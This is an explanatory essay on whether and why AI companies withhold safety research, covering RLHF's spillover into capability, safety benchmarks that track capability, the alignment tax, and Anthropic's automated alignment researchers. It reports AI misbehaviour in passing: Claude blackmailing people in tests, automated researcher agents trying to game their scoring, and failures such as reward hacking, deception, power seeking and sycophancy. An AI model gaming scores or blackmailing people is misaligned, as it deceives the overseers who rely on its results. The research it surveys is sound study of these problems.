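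Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their framework leaves out the general benefits of science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of developers, so they did not claim that such research should stay secret. They also did not measure how often each outcome occurs.

They also rejected a common argument for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. One company's paper does less harm if rivals would soon have found the method anyway. But if every company reasons this way, they will all publish, and each will be right that its own paper made little difference. The argument is strongest when a rival's paper is already on its way, and much weaker when someone who wants to publish is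 only guessing that a rival soon will.

### How competition became a reason

Shevlane and Dafoe were concerned with attackers. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training data and the training method.

By 2023, OpenAI had roughly reversed its approach to GPT-2. In 2019, outsiders could read how the model worked but could not use the best version. In 2023, anyone could pay to use GPT-4, but OpenAI did not explain how it had built the model. The 2023 approach is better suited to stopping rivals than attackers, most of whom want to use a model and have no means of training one. It also has a safety rationale, because a company that keeps the weights can monitor its users and block some of them, and publishing training details could help other developers build more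 capable models sooner. But since safety and competition were both reasons to leave out the same details, a reader of the GPT-4 report can't tell how much each contributed to the decision.

Google DeepMind reportedly went further by delaying some research papers. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI, to stop competitors from benefiting (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute. Google's public position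 in 2019, as quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, was that it reviewed research for "potential risks for abuse" before sharing it, with no mention of competitors.

METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a paper on monitoring today's models, if embargoed for six months, would come out when the best models could complete tasks about 3.2 times as long. Some of its methods would still work, but researchers elsewhere would have lost six months in which to test them.

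It isn't clear how much safety research the embargo covers. The scientists who spoke to the *Financial Times* described a separate reluctance to publish work that made Gemini, Google's main model, look less capable or less safe than its rivals. This reluctance is more worrying for safety than a delay to papers on training methods, because outsiders need to see evidence that a model is unsafe.

### What the companies publish about safety

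OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published substantial safety research, but it is harder to establish what they leave unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post with evidence up to mid-2025, combines public statements with answers from current and former employees, many of them unnamed.

| Company | On the record | From unnamed staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most work relevant to existential risk is published. Steven Adler, a former employee, met resistance to publishing such work. | Getting approval has become harder, especially for policy papers that describe a problem without a solution. The former Superalignment team, which worked on controlling much smarter AI, was mostly free to publish. |
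| Google DeepMind | The company says it remains committed to publishing. | Some strategic papers wait six months, and authors have to convince several colleagues. Managers are wary of work that helps rivals or reflects badly on Gemini. |
| Anthropic | No statement of when it withholds safety research. | In late 2023, its policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though not all of it. Researchers are generally free to publish but weigh the benefit against the effort. |

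French-Owen and Gao may both be right. French-Owen was describing all of OpenAI's safety work, much of which deals with practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and attempts to get help with bioweapons. Gao was talking about research on existential risk, and added that other staff might find the pressure harder to ignore.

Anthropic comes out best in this comparison, but the evidence for that is the thinnest, because it comes from two of its own researchers whom the post's author asked in private. The DeepMind account comes partly from people who had left. Former employees can speak more freely but may have grievances, while current ones have reasons to speak well of their employer. Some of the apparent difference between the companies could reflect who answered.

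Employment contracts help explain why so much of this evidence is anonymous. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a November 2026 *Washington Post* report that many DeepMind employees in London had signed agreements not to disparage the company. Unnamed employees told the newspaper that the terms stopped them from warning the public about possible harms. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it doesn't hold former employees to these terms and that new recruits now sign different contracts.

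None of the three companies appears to have published a written policy in 2026 that explains when it withholds safety research. Such a policy would give outsiders firmer evidence of how the companies decide what to publish. In his April statement of OpenAI's principles, Altman promised transparency about when and why those principles change. Unlike the 2018 charter, the statement contains no commitment or forecast about publishing research.

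### Why a company might withhold safety research

A company could have several motives for keeping a safety result to itself, some better than others. Its motive would affect what it held back and what it was still willing to do.

| Motive | What the company would hold back | What it would still be willing to do |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing spillover | Methods that could make any model more capable | Share them with safety groups that don't train frontier models |
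| Staying ahead of rivals | Methods that make its own products safer or more useful | Publish them once rivals have caught up |
| Protecting its reputation | Unflattering findings and unsolved problems | Publish successes |
| Saving effort | Small improvements and unfinished work | Release rough notes and let staff discuss the work |
| Keeping training data clean | Descriptions of AI systems misbehaving | Give them to researchers on request |

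The last motive comes from a concern that the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". A model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people might become more likely to deceive people itself. Turner suggests that developers filter such text out of their training data. He doubts that researchers would achieve much by censoring themselves, since their papers are a tiny part of that data. The concern is a weak reason for a company to keep a result secret.

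The post's author thinks most unpublished safety work probably stays unpublished because staff lack time to write it up and many of the improvements are small. That seems plausible, because staff at these companies are busy and a good paper takes weeks to write. But these reasons do not explain the pushback Adler met when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk, or the embargo and extra vetting the DeepMind scientists described.

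Spillover and rivalry are the hardest motives to separate, because both lead a company to withhold the same methods from the same competitors. The best test is how the company treats a withheld method internally. Leaders worried about capability advancing too fast anywhere would try to keep it from their own capability researchers too, while leaders worried only about rivals would use it in their next model. Outsiders can't see this, but an auditor with enough access could.

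A reputation motive is easier to detect. If a company publishes many safety successes and hardly any failures of its own models, it is probably choosing what to show. Disclosing failures can hurt a company's reputation. One reader of the post recalled that after Anthropic reported that Claude had blackmailed people in tests, many news articles vilified Claude, while companies that published no such research escaped criticism. Managers may also prefer not to publish a safety technique that they consider too expensive to use, because critics would ask why the company isn't using it.

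Often several motives apply at once. Suppose researchers find a reliable way to stop a model from reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The method makes models both safer and more useful to customers. The company could withhold it to avoid spillover, to keep an advantage over its rivals, or to be ready for stricter regulation before they are. It could truthfully give the first reason even if the others drove the decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that developers might use misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves, and spillover would work equally well as an excuse. They proposed establishing a legitimate process for these decisions, so that outsiders would not have to guess at motives.

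### The costs of secrecy and some ways to reduce them

The main harm of withholding a safety method is that other companies release models without it. If any frontier model could cause a catastrophe, a method that only one company uses leaves most of the danger in place. Companies also waste effort solving the same problem separately. Academic researchers have to guess what the companies are doing, so they may repeat finished work or neglect an obvious question because they assume somebody has already answered it.

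Withholding research may also cause a company to lose staff. The data company Zeki found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers suggested the tighter publication rules had weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. Employees who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons for recent departures, including rivals' pay, low morale and valuable shares at OpenAI and Anthropic. The rules are therefore probably only part of the explanation.

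Secrecy could have one benefit. If companies can't copy each other's safety research, each needs its own safety team, which may understand the methods better and will take some resources away from capability work. But a company that doesn't care much about safety could instead go without a safety team.

Low-effort channels for early results, such as short research notes, would help with work that companies leave unpublished for lack of time, but not with work they want to hide. A law requiring publication would address hidden work, but the post's author notes that companies might respond by relabelling safety research as capability research or by doing less of it. Both would be easy, since so much of the work could plausibly carry either label. One reader of the post observed that scalable oversight, which helps people supervise models on tasks too hard for them to check directly, makes up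 a large part of the companies' safety research and is also quite useful for capability.

Companies could share such work privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, exists partly for this purpose. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to frontier AI. The public description does not appear to cover methods for making models safer or explain how anyone would enforce the agreement. Another reader asked about the Forum's budget, staff size and achievements, since some industry groups are powerful and others mainly provide good publicity.

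The Forum is better suited to sharing warnings about new kinds of attack than to sharing dual-use training methods. Its members need the warnings because they have to defend against the attacks, but they are also the rivals most able to use a training method to make their own models more capable. University groups could do less damage with such a method, but they are not party to the agreement. That may be why the companies agreed to share information about dangers first.

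Cooperation has continued since then, though little is known about its content. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Competition law may be an obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff backed in July would create a narrow exemption for sharing threat information (Jordan Mills, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Like the Forum's agreement, an exemption limited to threats would let companies warn each other but might not let them exchange remedies.

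Another option is to let independent auditors read the unpublished research under a confidentiality agreement. They could check the company's reasons for withholding it and certify that the company publishes what it reasonably can. They could also arrange for dual-use methods to reach safety groups outside the frontier companies. Only this remedy could distinguish concern about spillover from concern about rivals, because auditors could find out whether the company's own capability teams were using the method.

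Outside auditing would work only if auditors could report bad news. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) noted that in staged releases like GPT-2's, the developer chooses who gets early access and might drop a partner who publishes something unflattering. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the partners instead. Five years later, developers still have considerable power over their assessors. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Reuters reported in October 2026 that the two companies had sought control over what independent auditors publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. Even METR, an established evaluator, had to accept redactions in its assessment of Anthropic.

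## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a safety method that improved products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example of safety research that may have sped up progress in AI capabilities. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced its modern form in a 2017 paper, partly to make AI systems pursue what people want, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022. Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, has since estimated how much that work sped up AI development, and critics have argued that the effect was much larger than he estimated.

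### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a score, but many tasks have no obvious formula for one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. An engineer could write a rough formula for success, but the robot might score well without making anything a person would want to eat. People can tell a good result from a bad one, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the score from their judgements.

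For a language model, the developer starts with a pretrained network and takes three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. **Comparisons.** The model produces several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answers new prompts, and the developer trains it on the reward model's scores.

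The reward model gives each answer a score, r. It predicts that a person will prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), so only the difference between the scores matters. If the answers score 2 and 1, the predicted probability is 73%. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks the first answer and 1.31 if the person picks the second. Training reduces the total penalty over thousands of comparisons. The reward model can then score far more answers than people could read.

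This method trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, which are not always true or safe. The model can also learn to give answers that the reward model overrates. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent this.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The 2017 experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the one that looked closer to the goal, usually within five seconds. The agents learned most of the tasks with between half an hour and five hours of human time, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. One reason the paper gave for the work was concern about AI systems whose objectives differ from people's values. The other was that learning from feedback would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

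Applying RLHF to language took longer. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that a mid-2017 prototype was not promising enough to scale up. A larger OpenAI team finished its first language project in 2019, and some team members later began applying the method to products.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which was built from GPT-3 using this method. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and rankings. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

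RLHF also required little computing compared with pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for the kinds of tasks OpenAI's customers had. This finding is a good argument for alignment research on both safety and commercial grounds.

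RLHF made the model safer in some respects but not others. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but far more when told to be toxic, because RLHF had made it better at following users' instructions, including harmful ones. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on tests of bias.

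GPT-3 already had most of the abilities people wanted but often failed to use them, for example by continuing a question with more questions. RLHF made those abilities much easier for customers to use, and a company can earn money from that. The training did not make the small model more knowledgeable than one a hundred times its size.

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF and offered through a free chat interface. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and said they could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster.

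### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his defence that same January. He mainly argued that researchers can't work productively on harder alignment problems until somebody has built the basic solution. Several proposals more ambitious than RLHF use the same components. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge a question too hard to answer alone. The developer still has to train these systems on expensive human judgements. Before 2017, many researchers thought such training would need an impractical amount of feedback.

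Christiano also thought the effect on capability was small. He argued that other companies would have adopted RLHF once it became commercially valuable, and that imitating good answers worked nearly as well in the meantime. He also reasoned that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to accelerate it, so their accidental contribution to capability should usually be small. His "wild guess" was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days.

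Some of that loss might not matter. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous level, so losing a few days in the early years would matter less than losing a few days at the end. Holding back RLHF could also have hidden how capable models already were and led to a more sudden surge of investment later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) formalizes Christiano's point in a model where the knowledge gained from a month of safety research depends on how capable current models are. If that knowledge rises steeply with capability, losing early months matters little. But nobody has measured how steeply it rises, and a steep rise would also make speeding up development late especially harmful.

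### The critics' case

In the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, the most detailed critic argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact and estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano first called that figure unreasonable, but largely accepted it after learning that the critic was counting all AI investment, which the critic put at $200–500 billion for 2023.

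They still disagreed about what the money would do. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought it was eight to sixteen weeks, because much of the new money would go directly towards building general AI and because there was some chance of a much larger effect on the race. The critic also worried about the number of companies involved, since regulation would be harder to pass with Google and Microsoft both committed to AI.

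Under the a-and-b test, a disclosure helps if it speeds up safety work by a larger percentage (a) than capability work (b). Applying the test requires converting these estimates into percentages. Neither side gave a date for dangerous AI, so the table assumes it was ten years away.

| What caused the speed-up | Who estimated it | Time lost | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days | About 0.1% |
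| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks | 0.2–0.8% |
| The release of ChatGPT | The critic | 8–16 weeks | 1.6–3.2% |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect, at one half | The critic | 4–8 weeks | 0.8–1.6% |

If the remaining safety work would also have taken ten years, RLHF had to save more time on that work than it took away. By Christiano's figures, saving a few days would be enough, which is easy to believe because so much later alignment research builds on RLHF. By the critic's figures, it had to save one or two months, which is possible but far from certain, particularly if much of the safety work couldn't be hurried.

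The estimate Christiano and the critic disagree about is therefore b, mostly because they disagree about what OpenAI would have achieved without RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He attributed its success to the chat format, the easy access and the public's surprise at how good language models had become. The critic thought imitation would have given OpenAI much less control over what the chatbot said.

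The evidence available at the time supports each of them in part. About 73% of the time, Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only on demonstrations, a larger gap than "nearly as well" suggests. Two later OpenAI models allow a closer comparison. Text-davinci-002 learned from highly rated answers without a reward model, while text-davinci-003 used full RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which the difference was real but modest. Average quality may be the wrong thing to compare, though. Another commenter suggested that RLHF might matter more for preventing the terrible answers that stop a company from releasing a chatbot.

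Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. The critic cited it as an example of a chatbot without RLHF, based on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Others blamed the replies on poor training data. Overall, RLHF probably contributed more to ChatGPT's success than Christiano allowed. This does not establish the critic's number of weeks, which also depends on how soon somebody else would have used the method.

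The critic noted that Anthropic was the only other capability-focused company to have built its own RLHF system in the year and a half after GPT-3, and that its founders had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic thought Schulman was a poor example because he was also motivated by safety. Another reader argued that if RLHF was inevitable, developing it early must have been neutral. Christiano answered, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." That is true of RLHF's harms as well as its benefits.

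Neither side gave a value for *a*. The objection Christiano found most compelling was that most of the follow-up research worked poorly on models of GPT-3's size. Christiano had expected debate to become interesting on models about a hundred times smaller than those it turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have let others develop RLHF and spent the time on something else, which makes *a* smaller than the defence suggests. People who believe that training on human judgements can never align much more capable systems would set *a* near zero, and then even a few lost days would be too many.

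### Induction heads and new architectures

Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has produced a smaller spillover. Most language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads draw information from earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, described induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a document, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely the next time "Ada" appears. The paper gave six lines of evidence that these heads might explain most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. The evidence was causal for small models but only correlational for large ones. The researchers hoped that reverse-engineering models in this way would help with safety problems.

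Designers of rival architectures also found the work useful. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes 100 times as much. State space models, which carry a running summary forward, can process 10,000 words with about 13 times the computation needed for 1,000, but earlier versions were bad at recalling specific words. H3's designers used the induction-heads paper to work out how attention solves a simple recall task, and built H3, a state space model introduced in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), to handle such tasks. Its successor, Hyena, matched transformers with significantly less training computation in models of under a billion parameters. According to *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), interpretability benchmarks partly guided Hyena's design.

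Alignment researchers who discussed these papers in 2023 mostly expected them to have little effect on when powerful AI would arrive. One pointed out that no advance credited to interpretability had yet improved a state-of-the-art model, since most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow. The designs later had some influence. H3 was a forerunner of Mamba, a state space model whose layers several developers now combine with attention, and biologists used Hyena's layers in Evo, a model of DNA. Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the transformer, and both built on state space research that had nothing to do with safety. The contribution from induction heads research therefore looks small, though the example shows that this kind of spillover can happen.

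It is harder to say whether interpretability's a is larger. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought researchers had written more papers using interpretability to improve capability than to improve alignment, and urged them to study models' values specifically. Another thought that discouraging publication would do more harm by stunting a young academic field.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

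Spillover would be easier to track if safety benchmarks measured something distinct from capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do. The title refers to presenting a capability advance as progress on safety, which is easy if larger models automatically score better on safety benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models a single capability score by combining 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They weighted the benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the combination on which the models differ most. The score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark's ranking of the models and the ranking by capability score, with 100% meaning an identical order, 0% no relation and −100% the reverse order. The capability benchmarks had an average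 correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers counted anything under 40% as low.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Human preference (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 79%, 62% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Questions used in research on overseeing stronger AI (GPQA, QuALITY) | 78%, 89% |
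| Social bias (three benchmarks) | −37% to 33% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy (calibration error) | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that bypass safeguards (three kinds of attack) | −43% to −28% |
| Ethical behaviour in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −88% to −81% |

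About half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. These include the measures of how well a model satisfies human preferences, which is what RLHF trains it to do, so a company can report better "alignment" on them just by training a larger model. But more capable models were also more sycophantic and knew more that could help an attacker. Small choices in scoring also mattered. Calibration error barely tracked accuracy, but the Brier score, another common way to assess a model's confidence, had a 96% correlation with accuracy because its formula also rewards correct answers.

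Later work supports the warning about labels. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ-accuracy, a popular bias score, behaved more like a test of reasoning than of bias. Recent commercial releases often report no other bias benchmark. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found a similar pattern in Ren and colleagues' data. Apart from the three jailbreak tests, many of the benchmarks that don't correlate with capability don't correlate with each other either, so removing the effect of capability doesn't leave a single quantity called safety.

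These correlations may be less stable than they look. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (+0.02). On one benchmark, the link with general knowledge was strong or weak depending on which score they used. Ren and colleagues had more models, but many came from the same few families, and all predate today's reasoning models and agents.

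Newer behavioural tests also give mixed results on whether more capable models are safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models misuse dangerous abilities, reports almost no correlation (0.10) between a model's quality and its safety. Wang and colleagues found that more knowledgeable models were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary reports from several other benchmarks that more capable models misbehave more. These results don't support relying on capability research to make models safer as a by-product.

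More fundamentally, correlations across models don't measure spillover. A developer might make a model more truthful without teaching rivals anything about improving capability. A defence against jailbreaks could let a company release a powerful model months earlier, even though jailbreak resistance doesn't rise with capability. Researchers could instead compare the same model before and after applying a safety method. Ren and colleagues doubted that researchers would keep doing this, because they had dropped similar controls before when a simpler score became popular.

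### What safety training costs

Studies of the alignment tax, or safety tax, measure how much capability a model loses when a developer trains it to be safer. InstructGPT, for example, lost accuracy on several reading and translation tests. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of it by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. They valued this result because companies may not adopt a method with a high tax.

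Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, reopened the question. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training them on either of two safety datasets made them safer but worse at reasoning, contradicting an earlier study in which one of the datasets improved some reasoning scores. Conversely, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning training can severely weaken a model's safety.

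Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the loss of capability from safety training, such as using shorter safety reasoning or freezing the parameters most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a slight loss usually remained. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic documents to a model's early training data to improve its later behaviour, which had only a marginal effect on general capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, concludes that the trade-off depends on the training and test methods, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety reduces usefulness. That seems right, since the results vary too much to summarise in a single figure.

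These measurements could be adapted to look for spillover, but researchers rarely use them that way. *SAVeR²* (2026), a November proposal for training reasoning models to be safe without losing general ability, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. The tax is four points if accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, but zero if it rises to 82%, so the measure leaves out the two-point gain that someone worried about spillover would want to know about.

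Even a complete record of a method's gains and losses would not be enough to calculate b, which also depends on who adopts the method, what they can sell and how rivals respond. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured all of this for any safety method. Benchmarks can also be very misleading, since InstructGPT scored worse than GPT-3 on several of them but was still a much better product.

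## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: publishing a working system

RLHF took about five years to get from a research paper to ChatGPT. A system that does research could advance capabilities much sooner, because a rival could use it on a capability problem the day it was released. Anthropic published two studies of such a system, its automated alignment researchers (AARs), in April and August 2026, both with code. The agents did well on problems with a clear score, which are common in capability research.

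### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, without being able to tell reliably which of the systems' answers are good. Researchers can imitate this situation now by training a strong model on examples labeled by a weak model, which makes some mistakes. Ideally, the strong model ends up better than the weak one.

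Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They scored each training method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

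Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and achieved a best PGR of 0.23. They then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same problem. Each copy had its own workspace, a shared forum and code store, and access to a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per hour of agent work.

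The agents did better with a little direction. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different examples. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR just under three times the human PGR. A fixed workflow also made the agents worse, because they could no longer test an idea on a small scale before running a full experiment.

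The comparison with humans is fairly weak. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so some of their final score may be luck. *Takes on automating alignment*, a forum post in favour of this kind of research, suggests that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, but few safety teams could afford to have people run that many.

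Transfer to new tasks is a better test. The researchers applied the agents' best method to two other tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions and code were correct. They could adjust its settings but not the method itself. It recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, still twice the human baseline. Another leading method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse on code.

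They also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, corrects the doubtful ones and retrains the student. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The Decoder wrote in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results had "vanished in production". Testing one idea on one model can't show that none of the agents' methods would transfer, but Wen and colleagues accept that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

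### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, moved from one research problem to ten kinds of misbehaviour. They chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and small open-weight models (ones anyone can download) that showed each failure clearly. The loop for each failure worked like this:

1. Four agents survey the published research and write up the methods they find.
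2. Five AARs, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the results so far. Each chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of the model reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The AAR trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five AARs to see. They then start again, for up to 48 hours.

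The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes. A method that raises a model from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. An AAR therefore couldn't get a high overall score by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

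| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the score instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
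| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

On all ten failures, the model trained with the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the AARs had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. However, some of the held-out benchmarks were similar to the ones the AARs had optimised for. The power-seeking benchmark, for example, was an unseen set of text games from the same collection. Petri, an automated auditing tool, provided a more independent test. It uses one AI model to invent scenarios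 meant to provoke misbehaviour and hold a conversation with the model being tested. The trained models behaved better on almost every failure and conversation length.

Most of the fixes were not very original. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from a 2023 paper. Originality matters less for safety than for scientific recognition, because a known method is still useful once someone tunes it properly.

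Agents in both studies sometimes tried to game the scoring, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method for a failure they had already published on. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the AARs' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

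The people never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them. The AARs' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Any method that failed a check on the model's general capabilities also scored zero. An AAR could adjust its method and resubmit after failing that check, but a person could not. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero.

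The AARs' apparent advantage depends on the comparison. Anthropic reported that on deception the AARs closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. But the AARs' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues, who don't treat these results as a direct contest, suggest that people choose the benchmarks, AARs find promising methods and people refine them.

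The difference in cost is easier to defend. Chen and colleagues put the model fees for an AAR at about $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five AARs working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $130, excluding graphics processors, compared with up to $1,200 for one person working eight hours.

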